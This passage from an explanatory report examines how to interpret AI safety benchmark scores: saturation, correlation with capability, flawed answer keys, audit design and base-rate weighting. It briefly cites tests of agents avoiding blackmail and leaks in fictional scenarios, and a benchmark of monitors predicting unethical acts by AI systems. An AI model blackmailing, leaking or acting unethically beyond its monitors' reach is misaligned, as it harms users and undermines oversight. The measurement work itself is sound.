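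Both studies found that most items add little to a ranking, but their results differ on HarmBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues found that random selection worked just as well. Spagliardi and colleagues had fewer models and judged success by rankings, while the other team mainly used the error in the estimated score. They also assumed that each benchmark measures a single safety trait, which they acknowledged might be wrong. They didn't look for traits shared across benchmarks, so their results can't show whether averaging several benchmarks makes sense.

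A short test can rank models well and still miss rare failures. If a model gives dangerous help on 1 percent of items, a random sample of ten will include none of those items about 90 percent of the time. Adaptive selection may not help, because it favors items whose outcome is uncertain. The failure may be on an item that almost every model passes.

### When nearly every model passes

A benchmark is saturated when its scores can no longer distinguish the best systems from one another. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes an index of saturation based on the scores of the top five models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) applied such an index to 60 widely used benchmarks of many kinds. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, 29 of them had high or very high saturation. That share was 54.5 percent for benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9 percent for those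 less than two years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

Other researchers use a fixed threshold. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), a study of reasoning tests, counts a benchmark as saturated once any model reaches 80 percent. By that standard, nearly all the tests released before 2025 were already saturated. A benchmark can be saturated under one definition but not the other. If the best model scores 80 and the next-best models score between 50 and 70, the benchmark has crossed the threshold but still separates the models well. Scores can also bunch far below 100, as they did on MedCalc-Bench because of its faulty answer keys.

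Scores on safety tests often bunch near the top. Spagliardi and colleagues report that 67 of 77 models scored above 95 percent on Anthropic Red Team, a set of attacks written by people. Their IRT ability estimates for these models still covered a wide range, with nearly five units between a model that scored 95.7 percent and one that scored 99.9. Much of that spread probably comes from the scale. On a test of 1,000 items, these scores mean 43 misses and 1 miss, so the odds of passing an item are about 22 to 1 and 999 to 1, and the natural logarithms of those odds differ by 3.8. The gap in raw scores was also too large to be due to chance. However, the estimate for the better model is sensitive to single items, because one more miss would double its failure rate.

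Two safety tests can look less closely related than they are when many models get a perfect score on one of them. When Wang and colleagues used a single jailbreak prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test could not rank those models. Its correlation with AgentHarm was 0.50 after adjusting for general knowledge. When they averaged scores over three jailbreak prompts, no model had a perfect score, and the correlation rose to 0.72.

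A saturated safety test may still be worth running for a developer. If almost every model refuses a set of plainly dangerous requests, that is the desired result, and the test can show whether an update has broken something. An 80 on such a test would be a weak score. Under the formula with $a=1$, a typical system ($\theta=0$) passes 95 percent of items of difficulty −3, while a system that scores 80 on them has an ability of −1.6, well below most of its rivals.

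### Tests built to be hard

Developers often respond to saturation by writing harder items, which lowers scores by design. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that recent models were close to perfect on its standard test for disallowed content and that the test no longer showed small improvements. It planned to publish results from a harder set, called Production Benchmarks, instead. OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its models "were not yet giving ideal responses," according to the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI still used this approach in its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6.

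Item difficulty can have a large effect on a score. With $a=1$, a system of ability 1 passes 98 percent of items of difficulty −2.9 and 80 percent of items of difficulty −0.39. If its developer replaces the easier items with the harder ones, the published score falls by 18 points even though the system hasn't changed. A system that scores 80 on a deliberately hard test may therefore be better than one that scores 95 on an easy test. We can tell which is better only if both systems have taken the same test or the two tests are linked by a set of shared items.

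Selection also makes comparisons between developers unfair. If a company chose items because its own models had failed them, those items target its models' weaknesses. A rival's model may have different weaknesses and score higher without being safer overall. A collection of items that good systems fail will also include some with wrong answer keys, so the hardest items need the most careful checking.

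### Do safety scores just track capability?

If a stronger model gets a higher safety score, the improvement may have little to do with safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens. They combined 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the combination along which the models differed most. They then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety benchmark:

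| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are missing | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

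The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so TruthfulQA was as closely tied to general capability as an ordinary capability test. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present improvement in general capability as progress in safety. They noticed that the high correlations were mostly for tests of what a model knows, and the low or negative ones mostly for tests of how it tends to act, but they advise measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability instead of relying on this distinction.

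The safety benefit can be real even when scores correlate highly with capability, because a model that makes fewer factual mistakes will probably mislead fewer patients, whatever the reason for its improvement. The correlation also doesn't prove that capability caused the higher scores, since companies that build stronger models may also do more safety training. The correlation matters mainly when a developer claims credit for its safety research. A developer shouldn't cite a higher TruthfulQA score as evidence that the research worked if any larger model would have scored higher too.

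The models in that study are now old, but later tests partly support its findings. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability tests than to one another, though privacy and unsafe behavior were negatively related to capability. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, the main measure in HELM Safety, resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. One reason may be that a model can miss a BBQ question by reasoning badly, without relying on a stereotype. Their over-refusal test was clearly distinct from tests of reasoning and knowledge.

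Wang and colleagues found a similar division for agents. On R-Judge, balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a general knowledge test. But a combined score from MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, had weaker or negative correlations with conduct: −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When the researchers added newer models, for a total of about 40, the correlations with conduct became −0.16 and 0.34. Both changes could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show a stable relation in either direction. Small samples are especially unreliable here. R-Judge and AgentHarm appeared to conflict, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the conflict disappeared when the team had results for 18.

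A lack of capability can also raise a safety score. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets credit for safety. This may have helped Llama-3.1-8B, which led on AgentHarm and was among the weakest of the 18 models on GPQA. Its score alone doesn't show how often it refused and how often it tried and failed.

### Hard is not the same as harmful

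One objection is that difficulty in IRT reflects only how many of the tested systems fail an item, not how much harm a failure would do. Nearly every model may refuse a plain request for nerve-agent instructions, which makes the item easy, yet one failure could be catastrophic. A hard item might be a request for a joke that most models misjudge but that would do little damage. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that their difficulty estimates depend on the models they tested and are not fixed properties of the items. They also converted graded judgments of severity into passes and misses, which discarded information about how serious each failure was.

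The objection is correct, and it matters most for shortened tests. Methods that select informative items tend to drop the ones that all current models pass, and some of those may test for the most dangerous failures in the benchmark. If a new model would fail a dropped item, the shortened test won't detect it. An evaluator can avoid this by having experts choose the items where failure would be most serious, giving every model all of those items, and using item response theory to shorten the rest of the test.

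An item's difficulty still helps interpret a miss, because it indicates whether most systems fail the item or just this one. If System B helps with a nerve agent when nearly every other model refuses, its developer has a problem that others have already solved. The developer also needs a judgment of severity, which has to come from people who understand the harm.

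## Are the remaining errors real failures or faulty and contested items?

Some of the hardest items on a benchmark have a wrong answer key or an answer that qualified people dispute, so no system can reliably pass them. A few dozen such items among 1,000 barely affect the interpretation of a 60 percent score, which includes 400 errors, but they can account for nearly all of the 50 errors in a 95 percent score.

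### The share of misses that flawed items explain

A flawed item has a wrong key, or wording that leaves no single right answer. Write $e$ for the share of items that are flawed, $m$ for the system's chance of missing a flawed item, and $s$ for its score. Flawed items then cause misses on a share $em$ of the whole test. The system misses a share $1-s$ in total, so the share of its misses that fall on flawed items is

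$$q = \frac{em}{1-s}.$$

A good system misses most yes/no items that have a wrong key, because it gives the right answer. If 5 percent of items are flawed and the system misses 95 percent of them, they cost it 4.75 points whatever its score:

| Score | Misses per 100 items | Misses on flawed items | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 4.75 | 16% |
| 80 | 20 | 4.75 | 24% |
| 90 | 10 | 4.75 | 48% |
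| 95 | 5 | 4.75 | 95% |

When a system's score on this test rises from 80 to 95 percent, its misses on sound items fall from 15.25 to 0.25 per 100 test items, or to about a sixtieth. Its published failure rate falls only to a quarter, from 20 to 5 percent.

The result is sensitive to $e$. Northcutt and colleagues found an average label error rate of 3.3 percent in ten test sets. If that share of items is flawed, flawed items explain 16 percent of the misses at a score of 80. If 10 percent are flawed, they explain 48 percent. The value of $m$ matters just as much, and it can be well below 95 percent if the system has learned the same mistakes that are in the answer key.

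Contested items can matter more, since there are often more of them. Suppose that another 20 percent of items are contested and the system matches the key on half of these. That costs it 10 points, which is half of the misses at a score of 80. On a test of 1,000 items, the 200 misses would then consist of about 48 on flawed items, 100 on contested items and 52 on the remaining 750 items. The system fails on about 7 percent of the sound items, roughly a third of the published failure rate. (Some of those 52 may be the grader's mistakes, so the true figure could be lower still.)

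The same assumptions can't hold for a system that scores 95, because the contested items alone would have cost it 10 points.

### Tests built from failures

A hard test built from items that current models fail will also collect flawed items, and their share can rise quickly as more models are used to select items. Suppose a team starts with 1,000 candidate items, of which 50 are flawed, and each model independently misses 95 percent of the flawed items and 15 percent of the sound ones. If the team keeps the items that one model misses, it has about 190, and 25 percent of them are flawed. If it keeps only the items that two models both miss, the flawed share is 68 percent, and with three models it is 93 percent.

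That calculation assumes that the models' misses on sound items are unrelated. Real models tend to miss the same ones, so more sound items remain among the shared misses and the flawed share rises more slowly. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the rise on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. According to one later relabeling, 11.1 percent of the original labels are wrong. That share is 28 percent among the photographs that ResNet-50, an older model, gets wrong, and 61 percent among the 1,892 that all 66 models in the main group get wrong.

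These figures imply that about a fifth of the mislabeled photographs survived the strictest selection, compared with less than 2 percent of the correctly labeled ones. Only 11 percent of the survivors were correctly labeled photographs of a single kind of object that none of the models could name, which is what the builder of a hard test would want.

Annotator disagreement is also more common among the questions that models fail. Guo looked at VQA v2, a set of questions about images with ten human answers to each. Fewer than half of the annotators had given the official answer for 19 percent of all questions, compared with 66 percent of the questions that all six tested models failed.

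These are vision benchmarks, so the size of the effect on a safety test could be quite different. But the effect arises whenever models miss flawed items more often than sound ones, which is surely true of refusal tests as well. Human review after the selection seems to help. ImageNet-A also consists of photographs that a model had misclassified, but people then picked out the clear ones. An annotator who worked without seeing any model's answers found wrong labels on 10 percent of them, about the same rate as in ordinary ImageNet.

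### What auditors find when they sort the misses

The smallest share of errors attributed to the model in any audit so far comes from physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions from four benchmarks and had physics PhD students examine all 250 answers that the benchmarks' own graders had rejected. They attributed 143 of the rejections (57.2 percent) to flawed questions or answer keys, 95 (38 percent) to the grader, and 12 (4.8 percent) to the model.

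Some of the faults were elementary. One answer key gave $-\sqrt{2}$ for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative. One grader gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same number. After the corrections, the model's average score on the physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent.

It would be a mistake to apply that 95 percent to safety benchmarks. A physics answer key can go wrong at any step of a long derivation, and programs that compare formulas easily make mistakes. For most requests on a refusal test, the key is one word and the right answer is fairly obvious. The physics audit also began with questions that were especially likely to be faulty. On two of the benchmarks, reviewers saw only the questions that GPT-5.6 Sol never got right in up to five attempts.

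Benchmarks that test whether a system can apply a written policy are closer to safety work. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine of them and rescored models' existing answers after fixing the faults. One tax benchmark's grader deleted decimal points before parsing amounts, so \$259,487.13 became 25,948,713. Correcting that and a smaller fault raised three models' accepted answers from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91. In another tax benchmark, the program that generated the answer keys omitted a line telling the taxpayer to enter zero instead of a negative number, and restoring it changed 27 of 300 keys.

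Xiao and Cai also found faults that raise scores. An official grader for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, left questions out of the average if the system didn't answer them. When they counted those as failures, one model's score fell from 58.0 to 47.2. A grader for an office task gave full credit to replies with the right total cost, even if they told managers the opposite of the truth about whether their budgets would cover some equipment. Another grader was supposed to allow at most one hour between scheduled requests but allowed 24.

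One of the nine, PolicyGuardBench, asks whether a summary of an agent's actions violates a policy. In one version of its test set, 60 groups of items have identical text but conflicting answer keys, so any system that answers identical text the same way must miss at least 61 of the 11,545 items. That lowers the noise ceiling by only half a point, but the full effect may be larger because the check detects a wrong key only when the same text appears elsewhere with a different one. Xiao and Cai chose the benchmarks and many of the cases deliberately, and they warn that their findings don't show how common such faults are.

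### Two audits of safety labels

On the safety benchmarks that researchers have audited most closely, more of the models' errors look like real failures. In *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a system has to judge 1,000 synthetic records of agents using software tools as safe or unsafe. Before the release, two reviewers independently checked every record, and a third settled disagreements. They changed the verdict on 5 of the 1,000 records.

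Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model that Li and colleagues tested, answered 76.4 percent of the records correctly and missed 236. If the reviewers had overlooked another five wrong answer keys, those would explain at most about 2 percent of its misses. The models tested are no longer the latest, but the calculation shows that wrong keys may explain only a small share of the errors when a model scores in the seventies.

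There are two reasons to be careful with the figure of 5 in 1,000. The reviewers belonged to the team that built the benchmark, and they decided whether the record supported the existing verdict, which makes it easy to agree. The records also came from a generator in which each agent's behavior was set in advance as safe or unsafe, so they probably included fewer borderline cases than real use would.

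Each unsafe record also has finer labels for where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm followed. The reviewers made 165 corrections to these labels, across 129 of the 497 unsafe records. Three annotators then labeled 50 of the unsafe records from scratch. They matched the benchmark 84.7 percent of the time on the source of the risk and on the harm, but only 67.3 percent of the time on the type of failure, which has 14 categories. A system that scored 80 on type of failure would match the benchmark's labels more often than any of the three annotators did. The best model scored 16.5. If every mismatch by the annotators was due to ambiguous categories, ambiguity would account for about 33 of the 83.5 points that the model lost.

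In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) studied benchmarks in which the safety of a request depends on the scene. For example, asking how to photograph moving trains is harmless from above a rail yard but dangerous from the track. They had 14 small open models give each scene a risk score. On 600 pairs of scenes from the MSSBench benchmark, one of the best models, Qwen3.5-2B, gave the more dangerous scene the higher score 88.0 percent of the time. But it labeled only 69.8 percent of individual scenes correctly, and it often erred by calling both scenes in a pair safe.

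Could wrong labels have produced that gap of 18.2 points? Suppose somebody swapped the two labels in a random share $\epsilon$ of the pairs. In a swapped pair, every correct ranking becomes a wrong one and every correct label becomes a wrong one, so the pair's contribution to the gap changes sign. The expected gap is therefore

$$(1-\epsilon)G - \epsilon G = (1-2\epsilon)G,$$

where $G$ is the gap with correct labels. Random label noise can only make the gap look smaller. If a tenth of the pairs had swapped labels, the true gap would be nearly 23 points.

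This rules out random noise as the cause of the gap, but it doesn't show what share of the models' misses comes from bad labels. The gap also isn't entirely a safety failure. Moving the model's cutoff for "unsafe" would repair about half of it, and most of the rest arises because picking the riskier of two scenes is easier than judging one scene alone. Label errors that follow a pattern could also widen the gap. One annotator reviewed 20 scenes from the "offensive" category that the benchmark labels unsafe and saw danger in only 4. But leaving out that category changed the part of the gap that no cutoff can repair by 0.3 points or less for the two best-ranking models.

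### Real failures that survive the cleaning

Developers sometimes treat the last few misses on an old test as label noise and move on to a harder test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether this was justified. They ran several models on samples from 15 benchmarks, most regarded as solved. They inspected every item that at least one model missed, corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions.

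| Benchmark | Average errors per model, original | After cleaning | Share of errors due to flawed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10% |

Most of the remaining errors on SVAMP were noise, while almost all of those on Winograd were real failures. Readers could not have inferred this difference from the original scores, because the models made a similar number of errors on both benchmarks.

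After the cleaning, nearly every model still made mistakes on nearly every benchmark, and some of the mistakes followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first one more than 85 percent of the time. When asked how many buses a school trip needed, an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes added an extra one although the division had left no remainder. It did this in 20 percent of problems where the right answer was a prime number. These models are long out of date, but the researchers found the patterns only because they had removed the faulty items. Faulty items in a safety test could likewise hide a rare dangerous behavior.

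Vendrow and colleagues call their counts of flawed items a lower bound because they did not review items that every model passed. They would have missed any wrong answer key that all the models agreed with.

### Why checking only the misses inflates a score

Auditing only the items a system missed can only raise its score, because the audit never checks for wrong answers that were marked correct. Guo measured the effect on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model had failed. The half that comes from ImageNet has been independently relabeled, and by those labels the benchmark accepts no correct answer for 32 percent of the images. When Guo accepted the relabelers' answers in addition to the old ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5 to 70.5 percent. When Guo accepted only the relabelers' answers, and left out images that contained none of ImageNet's categories, it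 rose from 64.3 to 65.3 percent, which could be chance. Under this second scoring, 26 percent of the model's original errors became correct and 13 percent of its original successes became errors, so the changes nearly canceled out.

About half of that model's original errors (51 percent) fell on images with no correct accepted answer. The figures also imply that the model missed only about 60 percent of these flawed images. On the rest, it gave the same wrong answer as the key and got credit for it, so the 51 percent figure alone does not show that the model's real accuracy was above 80 percent.

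Removing flawed items has a similar effect if the model missed all of them. In the physics audit, GPT-5.6 Sol got 104 of the 202 *Humanity's Last Exam* questions right within five attempts, or 51 percent. The reviewers then removed 86 flawed questions, all among the 98 it had missed. The same 104 correct answers are 90 percent of the remaining 116 questions.

Ansari and colleagues had experts review all 50 questions in a different benchmark, on condensed matter, whether or not models had answered them correctly. The experts found flaws in 30. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 36 of the 50 in at least one of four attempts, so at least 16 of the flawed questions were among those it had solved. An audit of only the 14 it never solved would have missed them. The results still support the conclusion that the model is good at physics, because its average score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent after the experts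 repaired 29 of the 30 flawed questions instead of dropping them.

A system can also pass valid items for a bad reason. The unsafe images in MSSBench came from the web and tended to be larger than the safe ones. Barrios and Barrios found that a rule that labels every image longer than 640 pixels unsafe, whatever it shows, is right 82.3 percent of the time. The rule matched or beat six of the seven commercial models they tested. Those models didn't seem to be using image size, but an auditor who checked only their errors couldn't have noticed if they had been.

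### A sound audit

To avoid this bias, an auditor should review the misses together with a sample of passes that resemble them in subject and length, so that reviewers can't guess whether an item was a miss or a pass. The auditor can do this by grouping all the passes by subject, drawing some from each group, and weighting the findings by group size.

Reviewers should first judge each response under the benchmark's written rules, without seeing the answer key, the grader's verdict or the system's name. The physics reviewers on the four main benchmarks saw the key, the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review, and they knew the grader had rejected every answer they reviewed. Two reviewers still chose the same cause for a rejection only 71 percent of the time. The instructions for the condensed matter questions were better and required reviewers to outline their own approach before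 reading the reference solution.

At least three people should judge each item, and more if they disagree. They need a "contested" verdict for items on which competent reviewers still disagree after rereading the rule and correcting their mistakes. In both the physics audit and the ATBench audit, a third reviewer settled disagreements. This gives every item a single label, but the final count doesn't show which labels were decided by two votes to one.

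Only then should the auditor uncover the key and the grader's verdict to see which was wrong. Suppose the system passed 800 of 1,000 items, and reviewers examine all 200 misses and a random 200 of the passes. Each reviewed pass stands for four:

| Reviewers' verdict on the response | Among 200 misses | Among 200 sampled passes | Estimate for all 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 40 | 172 | 728 |
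| Unsafe | 110 | 8 | 142 |
| Contested | 50 | 20 | 130 |

Reviewing only the misses, and counting the 40 acceptable responses and the 50 contested ones as passes, would give a corrected score of 89. The full review gives a score of 72.8 if contested responses count as failures and 85.8 if they count as passes. On the uncontested items alone, the score is 83.7. The estimate of 32 unsafe responses among the passes is rough, because finding 8 in a sample of 200 is compatible with about 16 to 62 among all the passes. Reviewing more passes would narrow that range.

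Language models can help find suspicious items, but they are poor final reviewers of the cases that matter. Guo had two strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, check photographs from ImageNet-A and counted a label as wrong if both flagged it. The models jointly flagged 4 percent of the labels. A human annotator who labeled a subset blind found 10 percent wrong, and the models had jointly flagged only one of those errors. People miss errors too. When Guo mixed in images whose true labels were known, the annotator missed 4 of 14 wrong labels but flagged no correct ones. Adding known cases takes little effort and shows how far to trust the rest of the audit.

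The audit's software needs checking as well. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested five safety benchmarks by rewording the items and checking whether the scores changed. They describe several software faults that were not visible in the final numbers. In part of the test, the edits never reached the text that the models saw, so the scores would have looked perfectly stable. Elsewhere, the answer-extraction program could read only 44 percent of one model's replies and marked the others wrong. They introduced another bug while fixing the first.

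That case study covers two small models and an automated audit with no human relabeling. But a human audit also relies on scripts to draw the sample, match verdicts to items and recalculate the score, and a mistake in any of them could produce a false correction. An auditor can check for such mistakes by adding a few items with deliberately wrong answer keys and confirming that the corrected score changes by the right amount.

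### A third verdict

Most safety benchmarks have only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe." Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from 2025, has a third, "controversial." According to its prompt, which the ATBench team reproduces, this label is for replies that aren't explicitly harmful but "could become risky or offensive depending on context or audience." A company that uses the classifier can decide how to handle these replies, so a children's app might block them while a research tool might let them through.

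A benchmark's publisher could report results in the same way. For the audited system in the table, the report would list 72.8 percent of responses as acceptable, 14.2 percent as unsafe and 13 percent as contested. Readers who think contested responses should count as failures could add the last two numbers.

Qwen3Guard's "controversial" category is not quite the same as a contested item, though. It covers replies whose harm depends on the situation, and raters might agree completely that a reply belongs there, while an item is contested only if raters disagree about it. A classifier that called every difficult reply controversial would also make few outright errors but be of little use, so its developer should publish how often it uses the label on items that raters found clear.

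### Can a developer discount contested items?

The case for discounting contested items is that even a faultless system would miss some, so a miss is weak evidence of a flaw in the system. Counting these misses also rewards developers for copying one panel's preferences. Artificial Analysis took this view when it left judgment calls out of its Safety Index.

But people often disagree about the cases where a mistake would do the most damage. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed more about replies to suicidal users than about replies on ADHD. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 replies that one of three psychiatrists calls dangerous. If each psychiatrist is equally likely to be right, about 33 of those replies are dangerous, probably a far higher rate than among replies all three approve. A developer who drops these items from the score therefore loses the results that should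 worry them most.

A developer that knows which items its system missed may be tempted to discount some of them as debatable. It can usually find an expert who agrees, and nobody will look for debatable items among the passes. In the worked audit, 130 items were contested, and the system had passed 80 of them. If the developer discounts the 50 misses, it has to discount those 80 passes too.

How much weight a disputed item deserves depends on what the raters disagree about. If they disagree about whether a reply might get someone hurt, each objection is some evidence of danger, and the developer should take it seriously even if most raters don't object. If they agree about the likely effects and differ only about taste, the developer loses very little by discounting the item. Most of the "offensive" MSSBench scenes that the annotator doubted are probably matters of taste. Raters can also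 disagree about one label while agreeing about another. The ATBench annotators often chose different names for the way an agent had failed, but that is no reason to doubt that the agent's behavior was unsafe.

A contested miss is weak evidence that a system broke the rules, but it may still be a good reason not to let the system handle that subject alone. Two systems could publish the same three percentages even if one's contested misses were mostly rude jokes and the other's were mostly conversations with people in crisis. A publisher that reports contested items separately should therefore also list their subjects.

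## How often would the failures occur in ordinary use?

A benchmark's failure rate describes how often a system fails when it meets cases like those in the test. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful help on 20 percent of a test's requests about weapons. If one user message in 20 is such a request, the chatbot fails on one message in 100. If only one message in 2,000 is such a request, it fails on one in 10,000.

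### From a failure rate to a count

The share of real messages that belong to a category is the category's base rate, or prevalence. Write $F_i$ for the failure rate on category $i$ and $B_i$ for its base rate. The expected number of failures in $N$ messages is then

$$N\sum_i F_i B_i.$$

A published score also averages failure rates, but it usually weights each subject by the number of items the builders wrote on it, which may be unrelated to how often users raise that subject.

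Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on the share of passes and misses. They propose multiplying each failure rate by the category's base rate. To show the effect, they took refusal rates from AIR-Bench 2024 and base rates from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million conversations with people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. These are their figures for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from early 2024 that is useful here only as an illustration:

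| Category | Refused in the test | Share of real messages | Expected failures per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

(The paper's main text swaps the refusal rates for sexual and violent content. The table follows its appendix.)

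The failure rates for sexual and violent content are only about four percentage points apart, but the expected number of failures is nearly ten times as high for sexual content. Failures on sexual content would occur in about 1.15 percent of all messages, compared with 0.12 percent for violent content.

The base rates are the weakest part of this estimate. They are the shares of turns that an automatic classifier flagged, and two classifiers that the WildChat team tried agreed poorly with each other. Anonymous access may also have attracted people with requests they would not make under their own names. Across several collections of real chats, the share of flagged user turns ranged from 0.16 to 6.05 percent. *ShareChat* (2025) also found that the average toxicity score was nearly five times as high in conversations with Claude as in those with Perplexity. A developer therefore can't expect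 a base rate from another developer's chatbot to be accurate within a factor of two for its own.

The benchmark's items are requests that a model should refuse, but a classifier might also flag acceptable requests, such as one for help with a love scene in a novel. If a model should refuse only a tenth of the flagged messages, the estimate of 1,150 failures would be about ten times too high.

### How bad is each failure?

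A count treats a crude joke and a usable bomb recipe as one failure each. To estimate harm, we also need $h_i$, the average harm done by a failure in category $i$:

$$\text{expected harm} = N\sum_i F_i B_i h_i.$$

Suppose Model X fails on 30 percent of requests for sexual content and 10 percent of requests about violence, while Model Y's rates are reversed. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 80 percent. With WildChat's base rates, X would fail on about 1,860 of every 100,000 messages and Y on about 830. Y would still do more total harm if a failure on a violent request were more than 7.5 times as harmful as one on a sexual request, because sexual requests are 7.5 times as common in WildChat.

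Few benchmarks provide values for $h_i$. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Many use a scale from 1 to 5, but a 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 2, so multiplying by the grade gives a number without a clear meaning.

Money is one measure of harm that can be multiplied. Yu and colleagues estimated what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized chatbot service in a year, using results for GPT-4 Turbo, another old model:

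| Factor | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on copyright requests | 0.6% | Comes from one fixed set of known jailbreaks |
| Share of messages that are such requests | 1% | Counts jailbreaks on any subject, and omits plain requests for protected text |
| Chance that a failure leads to a lawsuit or payment | 0.2% | Divides US copyright suits by takedown notices, few of which concern chatbots |
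| Messages per year | 3.65 million | Assumes 1,000 daily users who send ten messages each |
| Loss per case | $31,591 | Comes from 202 court awards that vary enormously |

The first, second and fourth factors imply about 220 failures a year. Multiplying all five gives about $14,000, which the researchers round to $10,000.

The last factor probably makes the result too low. The researchers averaged the awards on a logarithmic scale, which gives a typical award, but the expected award is higher because a few awards are huge. They put an award two standard deviations above the middle at about $2.9 million. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, the ordinary average is about 13 times the figure in the table, and the annual cost is nearly $180,000. Yu and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration of the method, which seems the right way to read it. It is most useful for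 showing which factor needs better data.

The researchers also applied the method to newer models, using scenarios about teenagers' mental health. In those about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave substandard replies 12.5 percent of the time. But the estimated burden, which combines the number of conversations with severity and the shortfall in quality, was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol has 46,200 such conversations a month and Claude Sonnet 5 has 2,300.

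Dividing each burden by the number of conversations reverses the comparison, making GPT-5.6 Sol's figure about a third lower. The figure per conversation matters to a parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager, while the total matters to a health agency deciding which company to contact first. Both figures are rough, since the conversation counts are based on survey data and assumptions about market share, and the AI grader's grades exactly matched an expert's on only 77 percent of 30 replies.

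### When most alarms are false

Base rates matter even more when the tested system is a classifier that detects dangerous messages. Suppose it flags 80 percent of dangerous messages (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 80 percent of harmless ones (its specificity). On a test with 500 messages of each kind, it flags 400 dangerous messages and 100 harmless ones, so 80 percent of its flags are correct.

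In ordinary use, perhaps 0.05 percent of messages are dangerous. Out of a million messages, the classifier would catch 400 of the 500 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 199,900 of the 999,500 harmless ones, so only about one in 500 flagged messages would be dangerous.

The general rule is easiest to write with odds. If $d$ is the sensitivity, $f$ is the false-alarm rate and $B$ is the base rate, then

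$$\frac{\text{correct alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{d}{f}\times\frac{B}{1-B}.$$

For this classifier $d/f$ is 4, so an alarm always multiplies the odds of danger by four, whatever they were before:

| Share of messages that are dangerous | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 8% | 26% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 0.05% | 0.2% |

For half of the alarms to be right at a base rate of 0.05 percent, $d/f$ would have to be about 2,000. If sensitivity stayed the same, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20 percent to 0.04 percent.

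Tests of real classifiers also show that most alarms can be false when failures are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests programs that look for faulty citations in research papers. If 2 percent of citations were faulty, only 4 percent of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. Even the best tool would raise four or five false alarms for each correct one if 1 to 2 percent of citations were faulty.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict unethical acts by AI systems, recalculates its results for a base rate of 8 percent. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most a quarter of the unethical cases and at least 70 percent of its flags are right. At that base rate, a monitor that catches exactly three-quarters of the unethical cases meets this standard only if its false-alarm rate is no higher than 2.8 percent. The classifier in the example falls far short, with a false-alarm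 rate of 20 percent. The 8 percent base rate is the share of user requests that are malicious, used as a substitute because nobody has a good figure for how often the models misbehave.

A balanced test is still useful for choosing between classifiers. As *HALLMARK* points out, sensitivity and the false-alarm rate don't depend on the base rate, so the tool with the higher ratio $d/f$ will have the higher share of correct alarms anywhere. (This holds only if the messages themselves are similar to those in the test.)

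How much the false alarms matter depends on what an alarm does. If it suspends a user's account, the example classifier would suspend about 500 innocent users for every guilty one. If it only sends the message to a slower and better classifier, that second classifier has to check only a fifth of the traffic and still sees four-fifths of the dangerous messages, which may be well worth doing.

### Do test results carry over to real traffic?

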